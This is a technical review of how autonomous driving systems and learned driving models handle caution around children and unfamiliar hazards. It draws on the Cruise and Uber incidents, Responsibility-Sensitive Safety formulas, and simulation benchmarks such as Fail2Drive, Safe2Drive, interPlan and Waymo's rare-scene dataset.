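Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, seems to have lacked a reliable trigger for caution around children. In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal safety assessments warning that Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* describes a test drive from the leaked material in which the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 mph.

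Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles. Driving records could hardly confirm that, because Cruise's driverless fleet at the time, 950 cars, would need more than six years to cover the distance once, even if each car drove 50,000 miles a year. The estimate must have depended heavily on simulation and on assumptions about how children behave.

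The warning is about *additional* care. Cruise's cars did react to pedestrians in general, and that reaction would carry over to any child the software recognised as a pedestrian. But the child would get only the safety margin Cruise had chosen for pedestrians in general, which could be too small because children are more likely than adults to run into the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had already opened an inquiry on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians in the roadway. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) cites two crashes with injuries and two videos posted online, and doesn't mention children. Six weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) asked Cruise for documents on many aspects of its design. One item covered its ability to identify particular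 kinds of vulnerable road user, including children and pedestrians in unusual poses or clothing, and to predict their behaviour. Another covered objects close to the car that some of its sensors could not detect.

NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2025 without publishing any finding about children. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision and three an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The number of conflicts is hard to interpret because NHTSA's definition of a conflict included near misses that only one of the people involved noticed.

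Cruise did recall its software in November 2023, but the recall concerned how its cars behaved after a collision. In some cases a car might try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for instance when a pedestrian was on the ground in front of it. Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed the inquiry, so nobody publicly established whether its cars had been careful enough around children.

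### The Tempe crash

A driving system may also fail to be cautious because it cannot identify what is ahead of it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

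The software predicted an object's path partly from its category. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and could predict the same for a bicycle. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but could still predict from their movement that they would cross the road, though only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's category, it stopped using the record of the object's earlier movement.

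It never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
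| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and its design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was off, as it always was during tests of Uber's software.

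The car had detected the woman early enough to stop. It was about 50 metres away when its software first labelled her a bicycle. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, even within Uber's braking limits.

The changing categories were a sign that the classification was uncertain. A system like the one Waymo described a year later, which slows down for strange scenes, could have treated them as a reason for caution. In Uber's design they reduced caution, because the software discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road each time the category changed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it.

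### Caution based on what could happen

Developers can instead base caution on how other road users might move, whatever they look like. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It sets out formulas for how a car should drive so that it doesn't cause a crash, provided that everyone else stays within stated limits. When one car follows another, the minimum distance between them is

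d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a reaction time of ρ, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, d is about 26 metres. The formula has no term for the kind of vehicle in front, so a school bus and an ice cream truck with the same speed and braking limit get the same distance.

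Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also calls for care where something blocks the view. A simplified calculation shows how this could work for a child hidden in front of a stopped truck. Suppose the child comes out at speed w and has to cross a gap g to reach the car's path, which takes g/w seconds. The front of the car cannot hit the child if, wherever the car is when the child appears, it can either stop in time or get past first. The car needs a distance of vρ + v²/2b to stop, and it travels vg/w before the child reaches its path. The stopping distance must be no greater than the distance travelled, which gives

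v ≤ 2b(g/w − ρ)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

| Assumed speed of the child | 2-metre gap | 3-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 22 mph | 40 mph |
| 2 m/s (hurrying) | 13 mph | 27 mph |
| 3 m/s (running) | 4 mph | 13 mph |

These speeds are somewhat generous, because the child could still run into the side of the car. An extra metre of room changes the safe speed a lot, and so does the assumption about how fast the child might run. If the child might run at 4 metres per second, no speed is safe with a 2-metre gap. The approach therefore works only if developers assume that a child won't do some things that a child physically could.

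The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it lists a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The assumptions concern quantities such as speed and acceleration, and the aim is to make driving safer without restricting the car unnecessarily. IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions, updating the values as a scene develops and checking the results, but warns that following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

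Software that follows the standard still has to recognize road users, because the standard's assumptions differ between kinds of road user. In Tempe, an assumption about how fast pedestrians can move would not have helped if the software had applied it only to objects it classified as pedestrians. An assumption that any unidentified object near the road might move into the car's path would have applied to the woman from the start.

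### What general caution costs

A driving system designed to allow for a hidden child behind every parked car will also be cautious around parked cars with no child behind them. On a narrow street, the gap beside parked cars may be only a metre. If a child could step out at 2 metres per second, the formula above gives a safe speed of zero, and the car could not use the street at all. Even a 13 mph limit would lengthen the drive down a 400-metre street from 36 seconds at 25 mph to about 67 seconds.

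In practice, developers have to assume that most parked cars do not hide a running child. They need cues for where the car should assume otherwise, and an ice cream truck is a good one. General assumptions can reduce the number of special cases developers must list, but cannot replace all of them without making the car drive too slowly.

Google's early self-driving cars braked for even minor threats, and Fortune (2015) reports that the project's head, Chris Urmson, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be". In 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, a human driver had rear-ended them. Human drivers also rear-end each other, so these numbers don't prove that caution was to blame. Google nevertheless set out to make its cars drive more like people, for instance by having them creep forward at stop signs.

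False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a crash behind it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records an inquiry, opened in December 2022, into whether Cruise's cars braked inappropriately hard or became stuck. For ten months, NHTSA was investigating Cruise both for braking too hard and for taking too little care around pedestrians. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis in August 2024 over the unexpected braking. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, software updates reduced the problem by improving perception, prediction and planning. Better recognition may therefore reduce needless braking without making a car less careful around people, but NHTSA's two closing documents don't report whether Cruise's cars achieved both.

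## Simulation experiments that change one thing at a time

Company documents describe what should make a car cautious, but experiments are needed to find out what does. In a simulator, researchers can have a pedestrian cross in front of a driving model, then replace the pedestrian with a deer and rerun the scene with the same road and traffic. If the model reliably stops for the pedestrian and hits the deer, its caution depended on something about the pedestrian. Most of these experiments use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. None of them includes a school bus with its stop arm out, but several make similar swaps.

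### Scores on familiar routes

Most developers of CARLA models report results on *Bench2Drive*, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) created because researchers had mostly been testing end-to-end models open-loop. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, five for each of 44 traffic situations. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, explain its two main scores. The first is

driving score = route completion × infraction score

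Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1, and each collision or traffic violation multiplies it by a penalty factor. If the factor for a collision is 0.6, a car that finishes its route after one collision scores 60. The second score, the success rate, is the percentage of routes that a model handles correctly, so a scrape lowers it as much as a serious crash.

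Models have improved fast on both. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates from 16.4% for UniAD, a 2023 model, to 76.2% for its own model. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 95 for its model TFv6, close to the 97 of the rule-based expert that many of these models imitate. The expert has direct access to the simulator's data.

Developers usually train and test CARLA models on the same kinds of situation, as Gerstenecker and colleagues point out, so a high score may come partly from memorising scenes. When the same group trained their model PlanT 2.0 without any driving from the test town, its score on long routes there fell from 28.6 to 13.4, although less varied training data may explain part of the fall.

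### Fail2Drive's matched pairs

*Fail2Drive*, from April 2026, tests learned driving models on pairs of routes that have the same location and traffic but differ in one deliberate change. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs in one large CARLA town, with routes averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair is familiar, with a standard CARLA situation or just an ordinary road. The other has a change from one of 17 classes, such as animals in place of pedestrians. The researchers ran seven models on every route with three random seeds, without further training.

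They combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

H = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that uses one front camera, has a driving score (DS) of 82.6 and a success rate (SR) of 79.3% on familiar routes. H, the harmonic mean of the two, is 80.9. On altered routes, DS falls to 71.7, SR to 55.0% and H to 62.2. The generalisation gap is the relative drop in H, (80.9 − 62.2) / 80.9, or 23.1%.

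| Model | Input | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Fall in success rate | Fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
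| SimLingo | One camera | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator's data | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Across the seven learned models, the success rate falls by 22.8% on average and the harmonic mean by 16.3%. The driving score falls by only about 8.6%, because a model that fails a route still gets partial credit. PlanT 2.0 has the largest fall, although the simulator gives it the exact positions of nearby objects.

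The expert's score fell only slightly, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations. Its score therefore shows that software written for these scenes can handle them, but is not evidence that rules for familiar scenes carry over to unfamiliar ones. The expert is also an imperfect check on difficulty. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine so that it stuck out into the lane but always left enough room for the car. The expert supplied with *Fail2Drive* hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD got past cleanly in 20 of 36.

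Results also differ greatly between kinds of change, which the overall figures don't show. The next table gives the fall in the harmonic mean for the four strongest learned models under each kind of change.

| What the altered scene requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | 5.6% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
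| Steering around something unfamiliar | 27.1% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 44.4% | 33.6% |
| A new kind of behaviour | 46.6% | 64.2% | 43.9% | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Ignoring something harmless | 4.1% gain | 5.9% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 4.4% |

### Slowing for something unfamiliar

The 7.2% average is the most encouraging result in *Fail2Drive*. The models seem to have learned fairly generally to slow down when something is in the way, and they mostly cope when the obstacle looks different but has the same size and posture. They respond better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which fits this pattern.

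The emergency-vehicle test comes closest to showing whether caution learned for a special case carries over. In CARLA's standard scenes, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the other car has priority. Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car that crossed in the same way, so the danger was the same but no longer came from the type of vehicle associated with it in training. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, though the researchers don't report how many more.

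Gerstenecker and colleagues deliberately designed PlanT 2.0 to be cautious around emergency vehicles. They report that the model receives these vehicles as a separate category so that it can react to them differently. The original expert that the model imitated sometimes crossed the junction first if it had time, so they added rules to prevent this. Some of the resulting caution evidently did not carry over to an ordinary car on the same course.

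One class in *Fail2Drive* closely resembles the ice cream truck case. A pedestrian comes out from behind an object that hides nobody in CARLA's standard scenes, while on the familiar route the object is a standard one. *Fail2Drive* gives no separate result for this class. The class appears to belong to the slowing category, where a complete collapse in performance on one class would probably have noticeably lowered the average. But a model can pass this test by braking once the pedestrian is in view, without slowing down beforehand as a careful driver would when passing an ice cream truck.

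### Steering around something unfamiliar

Models did much worse when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. With new objects blocking the lane, the harmonic mean dropped to between 11 and 12 for HiP-AD, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, and to 23 for TransFuser++. The objects were large and plainly visible. In one example, TransFuser++'s lidar data clearly showed the obstacle, but the model detected no object there.

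Construction sites show which cues the models were using. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed parts of a standard CARLA construction site and left the rest in the lane:

| Model | Part removed | Harmonic mean before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Warning sign | 33.15 | 0.00 |
| SimLingo | Warning sign | 75.74 | 56.12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones | 100.00 | 0.00 |

PlanT 2.0 did not steer around the large warning sign that still blocked its lane, even though it had the sign's exact position. All three models learned from versions of the same expert, but TransFuser++ depended on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones. The sign and the cones always appear together in the standard scenes, so a model can learn either one as a shortcut and do equally well in training.

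Gerstenecker and colleagues had found this dependence on cones in their earlier tests of PlanT 2.0, where they edited the model's list of objects and looked at the path it planned. They also found that when they moved the construction site into the opposite lane or to the right of the car's path, the model still planned to steer as if the site were straight ahead. One reason is that construction sites were the only static obstacles in the input it was trained on. Training on a wider range of obstacles would probably have made its plans depend more on where an obstacle was.

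Another test looked at caution before a danger appears. In one standard CARLA scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the driving model. PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before the parked car moved, but the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scene, so the model could simply recognise it. When the researchers placed the model's car within 6 metres of the parked one, a position it had never been in during training, the model planned to drive at 36 km/h (22 mph) and would have hit the other car. It had learned to slow down in advance for a particular scene, and did not do so when the timing changed.

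A similar problem arises once PlanT 2.0 starts to pull out around an obstacle. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so the road is always clear in the training data when the car is at an angle. The researchers rotated the car while leaving oncoming traffic in place. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic.

Some of PlanT 2.0's limits come from its design. The model receives pedestrians as input only while they are moving. Otherwise, the car might stop and wait for a pedestrian whom the simulator keeps still until the car comes closer. Children standing in a queue for ice cream would therefore be missing from the model's input.

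### New kinds of behaviour

Performance fell most in scenes that required behavior that was rare or absent in the expert's demonstrations. In some, a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, and the car had to follow slowly or overtake safely. In others, a pedestrian crossed while the car was passing a construction site, or an obstacle blocked the whole road for 60 seconds and the car had to stop and wait.

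SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68 when pedestrians were walking in its lane, and it collided in 87% of those runs. It slowed down, but often came too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. Its written commentary frequently mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The caution SimLingo had learned for following vehicles did not transfer well to people on foot.

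With the road fully blocked, TransFuser++ lost 26.7% and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%. In an extreme version, a wall stood across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models fell from about 100 to 0. The photograph might fool a camera, but it should not have fooled TransFuser++'s lidar.

The 53.6% average is harder to interpret than the averages for slowing and steering. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced a pedestrian with an animal, something crossed the road on both the familiar and the unfamiliar route. In this category, the familiar route lacks the hazard. SimLingo scored its 98.50 on the same road with nobody walking on it, and the familiar construction site has no pedestrian crossing. The drop therefore combines the effect of adding a hazard with the effect of its being unfamiliar, and a model might have done badly around pedestrians in the lane even after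 some training on them. The high collision rate is still alarming, but it doesn't measure how much caution failed to transfer.

Bulat and colleagues varied one measured quantity over many steps. In one series, two cars were parked on opposite sides of the road, and the gap between them shrank from 3.64 metres to nothing. TransFuser++ and TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the parked cars as far as 55 metres.

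In other series, the car had to turn left across a stream of oncoming traffic. On 29 occasions, the gaps were too short to cross safely, whether the car started from a standstill or kept rolling. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD never waited, TFv6 waited 6 times and the rule-based expert waited 13 times. So a model that reliably stops for a blocked road may have no general tendency to wait when going ahead is unsafe.

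### Ignoring something harmless

Models scored well when the right response was to carry on driving. The changes in these scenes included construction sites beside the road, crowds standing on the pavement, and pictures of a child or a red light on an advertisement or bus stop. Two models, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, showed misplaced caution, driving about 10% slower on average in the altered scenes. With a construction site in the next lane, SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lanes but usually carried on, while PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its way.

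The small average fall of 4.4% may not reflect good judgement. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that, in unfamiliar situations, the models mostly defaulted to following their lane. This habit could explain both the best category and the worst, because a model that ignored everything except its lane would do very well here and very badly when pedestrians were walking in the lane.

To test whether an object's identity affects caution, Bulat and colleagues placed 14 roadside objects, one at a time, half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres of road free. HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++ passed every object cleanly in every run. TFv6 passed twelve of them every time, including a playground slide and a dog house, but failed to get past the vending machine in two of three runs and the plastic chair in two of three. These four failures in 42 runs could be partly chance. TFv6 also failed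 to get past a vending machine and two waste bins at the roadside in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into the lane. It seems to have reacted to clutter, and a developer could easily mistake that for sensible caution.

### Hazards that a model detects but does not brake for

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that fails to slow for an unfamiliar danger has failed to recognise it. They used *Fail2Drive*'s tools to test Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, on pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

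The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect obstacles from the model's internal representation of the images. It scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model's planned path ran into it. The representation contained the information about the obstacle, but that information had too little influence on the path.

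The model's written reasoning had little influence on its plan either. The researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres away from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. Its plan depended much more on how fast the car had been going.

To check that the model could brake, Cercola and colleagues constrained its path generator using the obstacle's exact position, without retraining anything. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%, and the remaining collisions all occurred in cases with the obstacle at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop. In closed-loop tests using scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle in 24 scenes. It hit the vehicle in 13 of them without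 the constraint and in none with it. The researchers told the system where to stop, so these tests did not require it to do the hard part, which is identifying what deserves caution.

A developer might show that a model groups ice cream trucks with school buses internally, or that it describes both as places where children may appear, but neither finding would establish that the model slows down for both.

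### Safe2Drive

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested TFv6 and SimLingo on 100 CARLA routes with common hazards. In 75 routes the car drives through a work zone, in 10 it meets pedestrians who cross illegally or stand at a junction, and in 15 something hides a vulnerable road user, such as a child behind a stationary bus or a construction worker behind a construction vehicle.

| Situation | Routes | TFv6 driving score | TFv6 routes with a collision | SimLingo driving score | SimLingo routes with a collision |
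|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

Success rates were 37% for TFv6 and 48% for SimLingo, but a "success" in this benchmark can evidently include a collision. Of the 15 routes with hidden road users, SimLingo succeeded on 12 and had a collision on 6, so at least 3 of the successful routes must have included a collision.

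In one scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to TFv6 for 1.2 seconds before the collision, and the model braked, accelerated again, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h (13 mph). SimLingo had only 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 35.9 km/h (22 mph). Sahu and colleagues stress that neither model braked steadily, but SimLingo's speed before the child appeared also mattered. If it was already travelling at about its impact speed, it covered roughly 6.5 metres while the child was visible. Stopping from that speed takes about 8.3 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared. Even if SimLingo had braked instantly, it would have hit the child at about 17 km/h (10 mph), so it would have had to slow down before the child appeared to avoid the collision.

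Sahu and colleagues compare these results with the models' published scores on *Bench2Drive*, which were 94.70 for this version of TFv6 and 85.07 for SimLingo, and find falls of 58% and 52%. Unlike *Fail2Drive*, *Safe2Drive* has no matched familiar routes. It differs from *Bench2Drive* in its roads, traffic, weather and hazards, and three-quarters of its routes are work zones. The paper also does not report a rule-based driver's score, which would show how hard the routes are. SimLingo's driving score fell by only 13.2% from *Fail2Drive*'s familiar routes to the matched unfamiliar ones, so much of the larger fall may come from harder routes rather than unfamiliar ones. The collisions are good evidence that these models are unsafe in such scenes, but the size of the fall is weak evidence about transfer.

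Weather comparisons within *Safe2Drive* have a similar weakness. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 48% of stormy night routes and 18% of clear day routes, but each route ran in only one kind of weather, so the routes may differ in other ways.

The benchmark's own safety score is also less informative than its name suggests. It adds penalties for failing to brake before a collision, touching work-zone objects and drifting out of the lane, then multiplies the result by a comfort score. TFv6 scores 11.85 out of 100 and SimLingo 15.27. The added safety penalties lower TFv6's score only from 39.95 to 36.88, and jerky driving accounts for the rest of the drop.

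### interPlan

Simulation can also start from recordings of real traffic. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) presents *interPlan*, a benchmark of 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. The scenes come from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with its own simulator, and were altered by adding parked vehicles, cones, crashed cars and pedestrians. All the learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving and none on the altered scenes. They receive lists of objects instead of camera images, so the tests cover planning but not recognition.

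The best existing planner, a rule-based one called PDM-Closed, scored 92 on ordinary scenes and 42 on *interPlan*. No purely learned planner scored more than 25. At construction sites the learned planners scored between 0 and 18, partly because a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for that scene.

The scenes with jaywalkers are more relevant. Pedestrians start to cross as the car approaches, in places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them. Five learned planners scored 0, 0, 44, 48 and 56. A simple rule-based planner that follows its lane and keeps its distance from whatever is ahead scored 66. PDM-Closed, which uses similar rules but checks only two seconds ahead, scored 48. In two scenes, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds. In another, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

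The simple planner's result is some evidence for general caution, since the planner has no special rule for bus stops or children. However, it also scored 0 at construction sites and accidents, because it never leaves its lane. There are also only ten scenes with jaywalkers, so one scene can move the score by up to ten points. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) extends *interPlan* with 80 more scenes, each with at least one added pedestrian who crosses illegally.

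### Chance, scoring and the limits of CARLA

CARLA runs are not fully repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same random seed and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 in different runs. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. *Fail2Drive* averages three runs of each route, but with 100 pairs and 17 classes it has only about six pairs per class. A single variation, such as the construction site without cones, can have even fewer, so the averages over whole categories are more reliable than the most striking individual numbers.

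Driving scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the scenes where parked cars closed the road, SimLingo drove on and hit them, and averaged 52.2. Models that always stopped scored about 40, because they covered less of the route. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes when the road is passable + share of stops when it is not)

A model that always stops gets a decision accuracy of 0.5. In series where stopping was sometimes right, BridgeDrive had a driving score of 71.8 but a decision accuracy of only 0.26, while TransFuser++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, and a decision accuracy of 0.49. *Fail2Drive* partly avoids the problem by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still finish its route.

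A more basic limit is that CARLA is much simpler than a real street. It reuses a small set of objects and scripted events, and the expert reacts to them in much the same way each time, so shortcuts are easy to learn. A commercial system trained on millions of miles of varied driving may have learned fewer shortcuts, or different ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that robust driving in CARLA is not enough for the real world but call it a necessary first step. It may not be necessary, because a system trained on real camera images could drive well on real streets but fail in CARLA because the pictures look artificial.

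### Before and after training

These benchmarks measure generalisation gaps, not transfer effects. PlanT 2.0 may still be more careful around an ordinary car that takes its right of way than it would have been without any training on ambulances. Retraining it without the emergency vehicle scenes would test this, and Gerstenecker and colleagues report that training takes only about six hours on two consumer graphics cards.

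Bulat and colleagues tested a model before and after extra training, though it controlled a warehouse robot, not a car. The robot had to drive through gaps in simulated aisles, some of which were too narrow. The extra training used demonstrations from aisles narrowed by heavy slabs and aisles narrowed by carts and pallets. The researchers then tested the model in aisles narrowed by stacks of cartons, which were not in the extra training.

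The robot's skill at passing through gaps transferred to the new aisles. Before the extra training, it passed cleanly in 11 of 35 attempts at gaps that were wide enough. In the version where the researchers retrained the whole model, it passed cleanly in all 35. But it also lost its ability to stop at gaps that were too narrow. It had stopped in all 15 attempts before the training, and afterwards it stopped in none and hit the cartons every time. The transfer effect was +69 percentage points for clean passes and −100 for stopping.

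The robot's original caution was crude, because it also waited in front of most gaps it could have fitted through. The result also comes from one robot, with five attempts at each gap. Still, extra training on related cases made the model less careful in a new one, which is a real example of what the invented system R does around ice cream trucks. The model's average decision accuracy over all three kinds of aisle rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a developer who looked only at that average would have seen an improvement.

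## Tests on recorded rare scenes and the role of language models

Vision-language-action models might not need to see every rare case while driving, because pretraining on text and pictures may already have taught them the reason for caution, such as that children gather at ice cream trucks. People had to write such knowledge into older software. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a child may emerge from behind a stopped bus.

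Questions about pictures can test whether a model connects the truck with children who may be out of sight, but not whether it would slow down for them.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Xu and colleagues built a dataset of 4,021 segments from the rarest 0.03% of Waymo's driving, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Each segment has images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). The segments fall into eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign objects, special vehicles, a hand-picked group called Spotlight, and others. The criteria for special vehicles mention only emergency vehicles, so a scene with an ice cream truck would more likely be classed under pedestrians, which includes people crossing where something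 blocks the view.

Trained raters find the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, a filter cuts these to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, including at least one that shows good driving. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a safety problem, a traffic violation or a late reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when faults combine.

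The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with these three paths, three and five seconds ahead. For each path, the plan gets

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' score for that path and m is the distance between the plan and the path, divided by an allowed distance. The calculation treats distance along the road and distance to the side separately, and m is the larger of the two ratios. At about 25 mph and above, the allowed distances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink at lower speeds. The plan keeps its best score at each time, and the final result is the average of the two, with a minimum of 4.

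These allowances are wide enough that plans differing a fair amount in caution can get the same score. Suppose the best path has a score of 10, starts at 25 mph and slows steadily to 19 mph over five seconds. A plan that stays at 25 mph ends up 6.7 metres further along, which is within the limit, so it also scores 10. If the best path slowed to 15 mph instead, the same plan would score about 6.3, assuming neither of the other rated paths matched it better. A plan also loses no points for being a metre closer to the truck after three seconds, although one more metre of room can double the safe speed when a child might hurry out.

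### Results on Waymo's scenes

Scores have risen slowly since Poutine, a vision-language model, won Waymo's 2025 challenge with 7.986. Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the best published score by October 2026, 8.135, for a modified version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. RAP, a conventional end-to-end planner, scored 8.043, so a model doesn't need to reason in text to do well.

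Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps language-based models use knowledge from several driving datasets, but their comparison supports this only weakly. AutoVLA, trained on three datasets, had a Rater Feedback Score of 7.556, while HMVLM, trained only on Waymo's, scored 7.736. Both are vision-language models that reason in text, and both scored below UniPlan, a planner without a language model, which scored 7.779. Poutine used extra data, but its training also rewarded it for a high Rater Feedback Score, and Xu and colleagues name that reward as a major reason for its larger gain from reinforcement learning.

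Fine-tuning a version of Google's Gemini Flash on Waymo's rare scenes raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test. The training scenes came from the same categories as the test scenes, so the result shows a small benefit from practice on rare situations but doesn't measure transfer from one category to another.

The overall score is the mean of the eleven category scores, so a model can do badly around pedestrians and still rank high. Few published results are broken down by category. *FROST-Drive* (2026) reports that its planner scored 7.856 overall and placed second in the Spotlight category, but that category mixes many kinds of unusual scene.

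### What a high score can hide

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested the score directly. For 151 of Waymo's validation scenes, they asked people to judge whether each planned path added a threat that was absent from the path the expert driver had taken. Their list of 32 threats comes from California's driver handbook and ranges from collision risks to poor lane use.

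| Planner | Plans with an added threat | Plans with an added collision threat | Average distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (rebuilt by the researchers) | 65% | 17% | 2.44 m |
| VMA (the researchers' own) | 53% | 16% | 2.46 m |
| RAP | 51% | 9% | 2.62 m |

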